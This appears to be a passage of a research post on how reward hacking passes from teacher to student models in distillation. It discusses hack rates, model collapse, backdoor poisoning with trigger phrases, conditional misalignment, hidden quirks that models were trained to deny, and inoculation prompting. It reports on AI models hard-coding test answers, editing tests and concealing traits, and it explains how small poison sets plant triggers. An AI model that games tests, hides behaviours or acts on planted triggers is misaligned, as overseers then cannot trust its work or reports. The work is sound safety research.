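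Two results count against the simpler explanation that training merely flattened the models' probabilities. No sampling temperature gave the original models both the valid answers and the close fit of the fine-tuned ones. Flattening should also have made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, but 10 of the 12 predicted it at least as well as before when trained on sampled answers, and 11 did when trained on full probabilities.

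Baldelli and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to a task without numbers. They asked each model to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions and to spread the correct answers roughly evenly over the letters A to D. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that would have to move to another letter to make all four equally common. Picking each letter at random with equal probability would give about 2%.

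| Model | Before training | After training on full probabilities | After training on sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 19.2% | 11.6% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.4% | 18.4% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 28.4% | 31.5% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.6% | 18.7% | 18.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.6% | 6.1% | 7.2% |

Training on sampled answers reduced the imbalance in eight of the 12 models and increased it in the other four. Training on full probabilities produced a large improvement in GPT-OSS-20B, but it also made the model much less likely to write a question in a readable format, and the percentages cover only readable questions.

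A web summary of an earlier version of the work, Chandar Research Lab's *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, has plainer examples. When asked for a random weekday, Qwen3-14B originally gave Wednesday a probability of 80%. After either kind of training, its most probable day still had about 40%, while an even spread would give each day 14%. Gemma-3-27B's four most common cities originally made up 74% of its answers. This share fell to 15% after training with full probabilities and 24% with sampled answers.

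These experiments test models on distributions and tasks they never trained on, which makes them harder than copying a rate of hacking. They are easier in another way, because the prompt specifies the distribution, whereas a distilled student has to learn a hacking rate, such as one in a hundred attempts, from the data.

The yes-or-no distributions in the test have probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, all less extreme than 1%. A model that never produced an event with a probability of 1% would have a Wasserstein distance of only 0.01 before the division by width. The results show that SFT on samples can teach a model to reproduce frequencies, but they don't distinguish a student that hacks 1% of the time from one that never hacks.

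### Mixtures of good and bad examples

Several studies have varied the share of bad examples in fine-tuning data, mainly to investigate emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, tends to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each and varied how many of the examples were bad. They then asked each model 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted the answers that promoted crime or expressed an intent to harm people. Such answers appeared once 25% of the examples were bad when the bad examples were subtly wrong health advice, but only at 75% when they were insecure code.

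These thresholds are consistent with proportional copying, which concerns how often a model trained on some wrong health advice gives wrong health advice. Wang and colleagues' score for the mixtures counts a different kind of answer, one that doesn't appear in the training data at all.

The thresholds may also come partly from how misalignment is scored. Wang and colleagues looked inside the models for a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity that is strongest on quotes from morally questionable characters. The feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%. If the probability of a malicious answer rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, its log-odds increase by 4.6, but a test with a few hundred answers will almost certainly still give a score of 0%. A gradual change in the log-odds can therefore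 look like a sudden change in the score.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) also used GPT-4o, trained on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. When a contextual trigger was present, the average rate of misaligned answers across all questions rose steadily with the share of insecure code. But on individual questions, the rate sometimes peaked at an intermediate share and then declined, or jumped abruptly.

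Dilution with unrelated data has a small effect on this kind of spread. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models trained only on bad financial, medical or sports advice with models also trained on ordinary chat. For some of these topics, the added chat slightly reduced the probability of misaligned answers. The topic of the bad advice affected that probability far more than the dilution did.

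The spread to unrelated questions can also nearly disappear while the trained behaviour persists, so a low score on those questions doesn't mean that the behaviour has become rare. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that training on insecure code had made misaligned, and briefly trained it on good examples. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

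### Measuring the trained behaviour itself

Fewer experiments vary the share of bad examples and then measure the behaviour in those examples. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) comes close, with very small language models that trained on a mixture of correct and false answers. The test presented pairs of answers and recorded which one the model gave the higher probability. When the false answers followed a single consistent pattern, the results were as follows:

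| Share of false answers in the data | Pairs in which the model preferred the false answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 90.4% |

The right-hand column is based on which answer the student prefers in each pair, which can differ from the rate at which it would write that answer. In the second row, a model that had learned the frequencies perfectly would give the false answer a probability of 0.6, and would therefore prefer it in every pair. The experiment shows that the models tend to follow the more common answer, but not how often they would write the less common one.

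*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) measures hacking directly, but as a score rather than a rate. Qwen2.5-14B was fine-tuned on 605 reward hacks from a dataset by Taylor and colleagues and an equal number of benign examples. On 150 new tasks where cheating was possible, the original model scored 20.9 and the fine-tuned model scored 63.5, using a rubric that runs from 0 (no hacking) to 100.

Deleting a quarter of the hacks, 151 of them, lowered the score by only 0.2 points. Replacing them with honest answers to the same tasks lowered it by 21.0 points.

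The conditional rate of hacks, meaning the rate within one kind of context, explains the score better than the overall share does. Deletion cuts the overall share from 50% to 43%, and replacement cuts it to 37.5%, so if the score depended only on that share, deletion should have achieved more than half as much as replacement. But if the benign examples involve other kinds of task, every hackable task left in the data after deletion still comes with a hack, whereas after replacement a quarter of the hackable tasks come with an honest answer.

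This explains the direction of the results but not their exact size. Replacing a quarter of the hacks removed about half of the 42.6 points that training had added to the score. The score doesn't show whether the student's rate of hacking fell by more than a quarter, because a 0-to-100 rubric may reflect how blatant a hack is as well as how often hacks occur.

The same experiment shows that the amount of hacking depends on the training method as well as the data. Training updated a LoRA adapter, a set of small weight matrices added to the frozen Qwen2.5-14B model. With a minimal rank-1 adapter, training raised the hacking score by only 17.1 points on a separate set of 50 tasks. *Correct, Don't Delete* therefore switched to a rank-32 adapter and different training settings before running the main comparison.

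### The missing direct test

No published study appears to plot a student's hack rate immediately after SFT against the share of hacks in its training data. Khalifa and colleagues have the most suitable environment for this. They found a hack rate near zero after SFT on data with 1.2% hacks, but they show the effect of larger shares only during later reinforcement learning. The proportional rule for rare hacks therefore rests mainly on theory and indirect tests.

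The direct test would mostly require taking enough samples. If a student hacks 1% of the time, 1,000 attempts will usually contain between 4 and 16 hacks, so the measured rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.5%. With 10,000 attempts, the measured rate will usually be between 0.8% and 1.2%, which is precise enough to distinguish a student that matches its data from one that hacks half or twice as often.

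The honest trajectories in such a test should cover the same tasks as the hacks, since the Qwen2.5-14B results suggest that unrelated benign data doesn't dilute hacking in the same way. The comparison also needs a student trained on no hacks, because some models hack without seeing any examples, and their baseline rate could otherwise look like something learned from the teacher.

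## What makes the student's rate higher or lower than the data's?

The hack rate that an evaluator measures in the student can differ from the teacher's because each step in between can change it. The developer samples a limited number of trajectories from the teacher, trains a student of limited size on them, often for several passes, and then runs it with particular sampling settings on particular tasks.

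### Small counts

Suppose a teacher hacks in one out of every 10,000 trajectories that pass the tests, and the developer collects 10,000 passing trajectories. The expected number of hacks is one, but the probability of none is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. The probability of exactly one is also about 37%, and the probability of two or more is about 26%. A student that matched its data perfectly would never hack if the data contained no hacks, and would hack at least twice as often as the teacher if it contained two or more.

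The standard deviation of the count is roughly the square root of its expected value. With 10 expected hacks, the count typically varies by about three, or a third of the expected value. With 100 expected hacks, as in the running example, it varies by about 10, or a tenth.

These errors cancel out on average across files, but a single file can be far from the teacher's rate when the behaviour is very rare. If the teacher hacks once in 100,000 trajectories, about 90% of files with 10,000 trajectories contain no hacks. In the other 10%, hacks are at least ten times as frequent as in the teacher's own output.

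All of these figures assume that the trajectories are independent draws, which isn't always true. vLLM, a common program for running language models, gives every request in a batch the same random numbers if the developer sets a single seed for the batch. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) explains that each output still has the correct probability on its own, but the outputs are no longer independent. In the extreme case, every trajectory would reach the choice between the solution file and the test file at the same step and with the same probabilities. One draw would then decide the choice for all 10,000 trajectories, so there would be a 1% chance that they all hack and a 99% chance that none do.

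Real trajectories reach that choice at different steps, which weakens the effect considerably, but it is still easy to detect. When Liu and Han sampled from five models with a shared seed, 6% to 9% of the outputs began with the same three words as another output. With a separate seed for each request, at most 0.3% did.

### Distilling from a student

Students often become teachers, so sampling errors can build up from one model to the next. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die that shows no 2 in ten rolls, which happens about 16% of the time. If someone reweights the die to match those ten rolls, it will never show a 2 again. This is a simple form of model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on generated data lose part of the original distribution.

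Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculate how long a rare outcome survives if each model exactly matches the frequencies in its data and the next model trains only on its samples. Let λ be the number of hacks in the first file. After k rounds of sampling and retraining, the probability that the latest file still contains any hacks is approximately

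1 − e^(−λg)

where g is 1 for the first round and is replaced by 1 − e^(−g) in each later round. Suresh and colleagues prove that g lies between 1/k and 3/k, so the number of rounds a behaviour survives is roughly proportional to its initial count. The formula gives these survival probabilities:

| Hacks in the first file | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
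| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

The average rate over many such chains of models stays the same. Chains that start with one hack in the first file still average one after ten rounds, but 84% of them have none and the others average about six. Every chain eventually reaches a model that either never hacks or always does. If the first file has 1% hacks, 99% of chains end with a model that never hacks. But with 10,000 trajectories per round, this usually takes hundreds of rounds, so sampling noise alone is unlikely to remove a 1% behaviour within a few rounds.

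Some experiments have found a much faster loss of diversity. Liu and Han trace this in their own experiments to the shared seed. They repeatedly trained a small language model, StableLM-2-1.6B, on 2,100 of its own text continuations. After three generations with the same shared seed, the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15. The fraction was 0.95 when they changed the shared seed in each generation, and above 0.99 when they used a separate seed for each request.

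Reusing the seed creates a feedback loop. Fine-tuning makes the tokens sampled the first time more probable, and the same random numbers then tend to select them again in the next generation. In four of the chains, a single phrase ended up in at least 99% of the outputs. The same loop could make a rare behaviour disappear or spread to most outputs, depending on whether the random numbers select it.

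With separate seeds, five of Liu and Han's eight models changed slowly, as theory predicts, but the other three became incoherent within three generations even though their outputs remained diverse. Researchers still dispute how severe collapse is in practice. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Schaeffer and colleagues, who argue that the severity depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in more realistic training.

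A category of outputs can also keep its share while its contents change. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained small image models for six rounds on pools of 128 examples. Each pool mixed real examples with the previous model's outputs, and they added noise to some of those outputs. In a dataset of clothing images, a classifier still labelled over a fifth of the final images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their reference share. The noise had made some other items look like bags to the classifier and had made the typical bags less typical.

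Similarly, a hack detector might flag 1% of trajectories in every generation, even as fewer and fewer of them contain the original teacher's hack.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a fixed number of bad documents doesn't always have less effect in a larger dataset, so their overall share isn't all that matters. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on up to 260 billion tokens, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. Each contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens.

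Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger when trained with 250 poisoned documents, but they did not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

This result is compatible with proportional copying because the trigger appears only in the poisoned documents. In the dataset, gibberish follows the trigger 100% of the time, however much clean text there is, and almost never appears without it. A student that matches both conditional rates writes gibberish whenever it sees the trigger and normal text otherwise.

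In the running example, the hacks are scattered randomly across the tasks. If the developer adds 990,000 honest trajectories on the same kinds of task, the 100 hacks fall from 1% of the data to 0.01%, and the student's target rate falls equally. But if all 100 hacks came after a particular phrase in the prompt that appeared in no honest trajectory, the target rate for prompts with that phrase would still be 100%. A natural cue, such as a test that no honest solution can pass, may have the same effect.

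The number of poisoned documents still matters because the student has to learn the response to the trigger. Suppose it initially gives that response with a probability of one in a million. To reach 50%, its log-odds must rise by 13.8. Each poisoned example raises them by nearly 1 at first, while clean examples barely lower them because they don't contain the trigger. The student therefore needs roughly the same number of poisoned examples however much clean data there is. With too few, its rate after the trigger stays far below 100%.

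Souly and colleagues found that models needed to see more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. They suggest a similar explanation, that learning the behaviour may take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse those that didn't. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how often the models complied with requests containing the trigger, and they still refused harmful requests without it.

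Clean data still has some effect, though. In another experiment, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened this response. The model uses the same weights with and without the trigger, so training on one kind of context can affect the other. Souly and colleagues also tested only fairly simple behaviours and leave open whether complex ones, such as harmful actions by agents, require more examples.

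### Repeated passes over the same file

Developers often train on a small SFT file several times. On later passes, the student can memorise individual trajectories. With enough capacity and enough passes, it would hack on the 100 tasks where the teacher hacked and work honestly on the other 9,900. Its hacking rate on the training tasks would be exactly 1%, but its rate on new tasks could be higher or lower.

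Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, studied what happens on new prompts. They used a 3-billion-parameter language model as an "oracle" to represent ideal behaviour, and trained a smaller teacher and an even smaller student on some of its outputs. They then distilled the teacher into the student with full token probabilities, making 50 passes over a fixed set of the teacher's summaries.

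On held-out prompts, the student kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. Tiapkin and colleagues call this "teacher hacking", by analogy with reward hacking, because the student gets better at imitating the teacher while getting worse at the real goal. The term doesn't imply that the student cheats, for example by editing tests.

The effect didn't appear when training lasted only one to three passes, or when the teacher or the student wrote new responses for each pass. For a fixed total number of responses, using fewer distinct prompts made it worse. Generating two or three responses for every prompt reduced it.

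If hacking is one way a teacher falls short of ideal behaviour, more passes might bring a student that initially hacks too rarely closer to the teacher's rate. But Tiapkin and colleagues measured distances between whole distributions, which don't determine the rate of any one behaviour. Students trained on the fixed file also stayed further from the teacher on held-out prompts than students trained on new responses, although their training loss fell faster. It is therefore safer to assume that repeated passes could make the student's rate either too high or too low.

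### When the student is too small

A student with too little capacity to copy its teacher exactly has to make some errors. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the mode-covering loss makes a student spread its probability more broadly, which may lead to more mistakes.

Suppose 10% of the student's trajectories contain errors the teacher never makes, such as garbled commands or edits to files that don't exist. If the other 90% keep the teacher's proportions of 1% hacks and 99% honest work, the student hacks in 0.9% of all its trajectories and works honestly in 89.1%. Both rates are a tenth lower than the teacher's, so hacks still make up 1% of the student's coherent trajectories.

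Such errors don't quite fit the idea that collapse always narrows a model's output. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions of model collapse from the literature, including the loss of rare data and the appearance of outputs that the real data never contained.

Limited capacity may degrade hacks more than honest work, because errors within hacks have a weight of only 0.01 in the loss. In the earlier example, each of the 50 tokens after opening the test file had a probability of 0.999, so opening the file led to a complete hack about 95% of the time. At 0.99 per token, this falls to 61%. If the student still opens the test file in 1% of its attempts, its rate of successful hacks is about 0.6%. An evaluator who counts only successful hacks would underestimate how often the student tries to hack.

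### Temperature and top-p

The student's hack rate also depends on how the software samples from it. In a choice between two tokens, a temperature T divides the log-odds by T. If the student opens the test file with probability 0.01 at one point in its work and the solution file otherwise, the rates are as follows:

| Sampling setting | Probability of opening the test file |
|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 9.1% |
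| Temperature 1 | 1% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.14% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.01% |
| Greedy decoding | 0 |
| Top-p of 0.95 at temperature 1 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, and discards the rest. With a threshold of 0.95, it keeps only the solution file, which has a probability of 0.99, so the software never picks the test file.

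A low temperature suppresses a hack more if the student has many small chances to start one than if it has a single larger chance. In the earlier example with 20 chances of 0.05% each, a temperature of 0.5 reduces each chance to one in four million, so the overall rate falls from about 1% to about five in a million. This is a twentieth of the rate for a single 1% choice at the same temperature.

Lower temperatures can also increase hacking. Suppose the student hacks 60% of the time on one task in 60 and never on the others, so its overall rate is again 1%. With greedy decoding, it hacks every time on those tasks, and its overall rate rises to 1.7%.

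None of these decoding settings changes the student's weights. A student that never hacks under greedy decoding will hack at its original rate again when sampled at temperature 1, and later reinforcement learning that samples at that temperature can also produce the hack. An evaluation has to use the same settings as the intended application, or it may miss the behaviour completely.

The teacher's sampling settings have a more lasting effect because they determine what enters the data. Liu and Han, for example, generated their training text with a top-p of 0.95. If a developer samples a teacher's trajectories this way, a hack that depends on a single 1% choice never enters the training data. The contaminated share is zero, even though the teacher would hack at temperature 1 without the cut-off.

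### Tasks outside the data

The contaminated share measures how often the behaviour appears on the tasks in the training file. On other kinds of task, the student's rate depends on how broadly it generalises the behaviour, which differs between model families.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports an experiment with about 750 coding problems and 26 ways to exploit their tests. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models for ten epochs on 371 examples covering 13 of these exploits, then evaluated the models on problems with the other 13. When prompted to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 did so in less than 5%.

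After fine-tuning, the two models were therefore about equally able to find new exploits, but GPT-OSS was much more likely to use them unprompted. The experiment doesn't test the proportional rule directly, because the training data consisted of exploits rather than a mixture containing 1% hacks. But it suggests that two students could hack at the same rate on the training tasks and at very different rates elsewhere.

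### After removing every visible hack

If a filter removes every hack from the training data, the proportional rule predicts that the student's rate will approach zero, but it may do so very slowly. When p = 0, the slope of the loss is q, so in plain gradient descent on the log-odds alone, halving a rate of 0.1% takes about ten times as long as halving a rate of 1%. A student that sometimes hacked before distillation can therefore keep much of its original rate.

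A filter that checks only the final code can also leave reasoning about hacking in the data. For example, a teacher may consider writing a special case for each test, decide against it and solve the task honestly. The filter keeps this trajectory, and SFT teaches the student both to consider hacking and to decide against it. Suppose the student originally considered hacking in 5% of its attempts and went through with it in a fifth of those, so it hacked in 1% of attempts. If after training it considers hacking in half of its attempts but goes through with it in only a tenth of those, its rate rises to 5%. A student that already considered hacking in most of its attempts would hack less after the same training, because it would mainly learn to decide against it.

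Some traits can pass to a student even if neither the reasoning nor the answers show any sign of them. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) used 14 teachers that other researchers had trained to have a hidden quirk, such as flattery, and to deny it when asked. They trained students on the teachers' replies to ordinary chat prompts. A grading model flagged the quirk in about 0.01% to over 80% of these replies, depending on the teacher.

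Students generally confessed to the quirk more often if more of the replies showed it. But when Prasanna and colleagues removed all the flagged replies and trained new students by SFT, the confession rates didn't change significantly. So the students probably hadn't learned mainly from the visible examples.

Confession is an indirect measure, since a student may know about a quirk without acting on it. Confession rates depended strongly on the student's base model. In the main experiment, which used the teacher's token probabilities, students with the same base model as the teacher reached an average peak confession rate of 65% when asked directly, compared with 18% for smaller students with a different base model.

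In a separate experiment that measured a trait directly, Prasanna and colleagues used a system prompt to give the teacher a preference for a certain animal, then removed every reply that mentioned the animal or that a judging model flagged. After one pass over 16,000 of the remaining replies, the student still expressed the preference 34% of the time. When it trained on only 1,000 replies, repeated 16 times, the rate fell to 2%, with no loss in mathematical ability. The share of detectably contaminated replies was zero in both cases, so it could not have been used to predict the difference.

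## What does the student learn when the teacher hacks only in some situations?

A contaminated share of 1% can come from a teacher that hacks on any task with 1% probability, or from one that hacks often on a few tasks and never on the rest. Suppose a teacher attempts 10,000 coding tasks, of which 500 (5%) are too hard for it to solve honestly. It hacks on 100 (20%) of the hard tasks and on no others. The developer trains the student on all 10,000 trajectories, including the 400 in which the teacher tried a hard task honestly and failed, so p is again 0.01.

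### Hard tasks and easy tasks

Let w be the share of the data that belongs to one kind of context, and let p and q now stand for the teacher's and the student's conditional rates within it. The part of forward KL that depends on these rates is a weighted sum:

Σ w × kl(p || q), with one term for each kind of context

Each term is lowest when the student's hacking rate in that context matches the teacher's, so a student that can set its rate separately for hard and easy tasks reaches the minimum by hacking 20% of the time on hard tasks and 0% on easy ones.

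If nothing in the context distinguishes hard tasks from easy ones, the student has to use a single rate q for both. The slope of the loss in its log-odds is then

0.05 × (q − 0.20) + 0.95 × (q − 0) = q − 0.01

This is zero at 1%, so the student hacks on 1% of all tasks, including easy ones, on which the teacher never hacked.

Most students will probably fall somewhere in between, because a task's difficulty is only partly visible. Suppose a student classifies 80% of the hard tasks as hard, but also 5% of the easy ones. In the training data, the teacher hacks on about 9% of the tasks the student classifies as hard and about 0.2% of the rest. If the student matches these two rates, it hacks on 7.4% of the tasks that are actually hard and 0.7% of the easy ones.

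| Student | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | 5% of tasks hard, as in training | 50% of tasks hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every hard task | 20% | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Recognises most hard tasks | 7.4% | 0.7% | 1% | 4% |
| Can't tell them apart | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

All of these students fit the proportional rule on the training mix, but their hacking rates differ by a factor of ten when half of the deployed tasks are hard. That share is quite plausible if users mainly bring a model the problems they can't solve themselves.

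Rejection sampling widens the gap between the overall hacking rate and the rate on hard tasks. If the developer keeps only trajectories that pass their tests, they discard the 400 honest failures, leaving the 100 hacks as the only trajectories on hard tasks. The overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.04%, assuming that the teacher solved all the easy tasks, but the rate on hard tasks rises from 20% to 100%. A student that recognises hard tasks would then learn to hack on every one of them.

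### What the distinction is worth to the loss

Consider the original data again, with the honest failures included. For a student that can't tell hard tasks from easy ones, the lowest possible average loss on the choice to hack is still 0.056 nats, the entropy of an event with a probability of 1%. A student that recognises hard tasks is uncertain only on those:

0.05 × (−0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln 0.8) = 0.05 × 0.500 = 0.025 nats

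The difference, 0.031 nats per trajectory, is the mutual information between difficulty and hacking, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is a tiny part of the total loss, but the slope of the loss is a better guide to what training will do, as it was for the overall rate. For a student that hacks on 1% of all tasks, regardless of difficulty, the slope with respect to the log-odds of hacking is 0.05 × (0.01 − 0.20) = −0.0095 for hard tasks and 0.95 × 0.01 = +0.0095 for easy ones. These slopes cancel for the overall rate, which is already correct, but they push the hacking rates on hard and easy tasks apart. Each is nearly as large in magnitude as the slope of −0.01 that moves a student that never hacks towards 1%. A student that already has an internal measure of difficulty should therefore learn which tasks to hack on roughly as fast as it learns the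 overall rate.

The cue for hacking may also appear partway through the trajectory. For example, o4-mini cheated when it had found no solution. A teacher like this leaves its failed attempts in the context, where the student can read them just before the hack. If the student fails on 15% of tasks, compared with 5% for the teacher, and hacks after 20% of its failures, it hacks on 3% of all tasks.

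### Tests on the wrong tasks

If the student recognises hard tasks, an evaluator who tests it only on tasks the teacher could solve will find practically no hacks, however many attempts they run. A thousand attempts on the training mix would include about 50 hard tasks and 10 hacks. Running only those 50 tasks would find the same 10 hacks in a twentieth of the attempts, and would also show that the student hacks on 20% of hard tasks.

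Difficulty is an obvious cue to vary, but other cues are much harder to guess. *Conditional misalignment* reports training GPT-4o on a mixture of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was harmless. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the trained model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. However, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

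These answers weren't recipes, so they show a broader change in the model rather than a copied behaviour, but the change appeared only near the cue from the training data. The rate also rose with the share of poisonous recipes, although the conditional rate among fish recipes was 100% in every mixture. If the student had fully matched the conditional rates, its rate would not depend on the share, so one epoch of training probably didn't produce a full match.

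The mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat in the same paper give a larger contrast. The cue was a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling the model to format its answer as a Python string. With this prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time after training on 20% insecure code, and 25.0% after training on 90%. Without it, the rate stayed below 0.4% in all mixtures up to 90%. When a model trained only on insecure code was then trained on 10,000 harmless conversations, its rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions fell close to zero, but the rate with the Python prompt was still about ten times as high, at 0.41%.

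Evaluators who don't know what was wrong with the data are unlikely to think of testing with Python strings. Broader tests help somewhat. *Conditional misalignment* cites work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which safety training on chat removed misalignment from chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on tasks where the model acted as an agent.

### When the teacher knew more than the student

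A teacher may also decide whether to hack using information the student never sees. For example, the developer may remove the teacher's system prompt from the training data, or a provider may withhold the teacher's reasoning. Leo Gao discusses the general problem in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, an essay from the time of GPT-3. Behaviour cloning is maximum-likelihood training on demonstrations, so it includes SFT on a teacher's trajectories.

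Let x be what the student sees, z what only the teacher saw, and a the next action. The student that minimises the loss averages over the hidden information:

Q(a | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(a | x, z), summed over all possible z

Drawing an action from this distribution is equivalent to guessing z at random, with each value weighted by its probability, and then acting as if the guess had been observed. Gao concludes that a cloned model will be overconfident wherever the demonstrator knew more than it does. It will also ask for missing information too rarely, because it asks only as often as the demonstrator, who didn't need to ask.

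This appears at first to contradict the calibration results. Suppose a teacher copies a port number into its code from a configuration file that the developer has left out of the training data. The number is 8080 in 60% of the files and 5432 in the other 40%, and the student learns to write each number with exactly those probabilities. Its entropy and average loss on that token are both 0.67 nats, as Zucchet and Linderman's identity requires. The student's predictions of what the teacher would write are perfectly calibrated.

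The student's code, however, is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), because its choice of port doesn't depend on what the file contains. The teacher was always right, and a program that always wrote 8080 would be right 60% of the time. In the training data, a port number in the context was always correct and the tokens after it relied on it completely, so the student continues in the same way from a number it has guessed.

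Gao's statement that the objective gives no incentive for calibration is therefore too strong if it refers to token probabilities, because cross-entropy calibrates the student's predictions of the teacher in contexts that the teacher wrote. The statement is correct about whether the student's claims deserve the confidence it expresses in them, since cross-entropy doesn't compare what the student asserts with what it knows.

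The same thing can happen without any hidden information. In another of Gao's examples, a model copies a person who sometimes uses a calculator, which carries a small penalty. If the model is worse at mental arithmetic than the person, it will use the calculator too rarely, even though both see the same problem. Gao expects reinforcement learning to correct such errors because overconfidence lowers reward, but warns that the model may then exploit a flawed reward.

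Information hidden from the student changes which tasks it hacks on. Suppose the teacher hacks only after several failures in its private reasoning, and the provider returns only the final code. If the task description doesn't indicate difficulty either, the student learns to hack on 1% of all tasks, including ones it could easily have solved. If the description does indicate difficulty, a student that codes better than its teacher can still hack on 20% of the tasks that look hard, because the teacher did. Gao stresses that the problem "fails silently". The loss converges as usual, and the student's output doesn't show which decisions the teacher made for reasons the student never saw.

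### Asking for the hack during training

A developer can also supply a cue on purpose. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts asking for the unwanted behaviour, leaves the responses unchanged, and removes the instruction when the model is in use. If the student learns separate hacking rates for prompts with and without the instruction, the hacks in the training data affect only the rate for prompts with it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

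*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested its method with SFT in four settings. In the one closest to the running example, Qwen 2 7B trained on short Python problems whose solutions returned the value that the visible test expected. An instruction added to the training prompts asked for code that passed that test and failed on other inputs. The evaluation used ordinary prompts and, for each problem, two more tests that the model couldn't see.

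With two of the four instructions, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before, even when every training solution was a hack. When half of the training solutions were hacks, this was true of all four instructions. Instructions unrelated to hacking, such as a request to avoid C#, worked much worse.

In the other settings, the unwanted behaviours were relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and being toxic. The table gives the correlation between how strongly an instruction brings out the behaviour in the untrained model and how well the instruction prevents the model from learning it.

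| Training data | Model | Unwanted behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded Python solutions | Mixtral Instruct | Passing only the visible test | 0.57 |
| Reviews that score higher if they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Scoring by ambiance | 0.90 |
| Arithmetic in which the user is always right | Gemma 2B Instruct | Confirming a wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | Qwen 2 7B | Harassment | 0.69 |

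The method can be sensitive to wording. In the arithmetic setting, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made the instruction much less effective. Training for more steps also appeared to weaken the protection in the coding and Reddit settings.

Africa and Holmes, who repeated the coding task with larger models, are the best source for absolute rates of hacking. After ordinary SFT on hacks, Qwen3.6-27B hard-coded its answers on 96.3% of new problems. The rate was 4.9% with a variant of inoculation from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) that also mixes in clean examples without the instruction. These examples are direct evidence that the rate of hacking should be zero when nobody asks for a hack.

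### How much of the effect is conditional?

Conditional learning isn't the only possible explanation. Wichers and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to reduced pressure. If a model already hacks when asked to, its rate under the instruction is close to the rate in the data, the slope q − p is close to zero, and training has little to change. They express this in a formula for any trait:

change without the instruction = k × (level in the data − untrained model's level with the instruction)

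The factor k is the fraction of the change during training that carries over to prompts without the instruction. For example, suppose we measure this change in log-odds, 99% of the training solutions are hacks, and the untrained model hacks 1% of the time normally and 80% of the time when asked. If k is 1, ordinary training raises the normal rate from 1% to 99%, but training with the instruction raises it only to 20%. If k is 0, learning is entirely conditional on the instruction, and the normal rate stays at 1%. But without the instruction, the student also can't use anything else it learned from the data.

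Wichers and colleagues estimated k in a toy experiment with GPT-4.1 mini and traits such as brevity and playfulness. Across 32 combinations of data, instruction and trait, k was consistently close to 1 and slightly lower for large changes. On that evidence, reduced pressure accounts for most of the effect. Their coding experiment with Qwen 2 fits this explanation less well, because none of the instructions made the untrained model hack, yet some still protected it from learning to hack.

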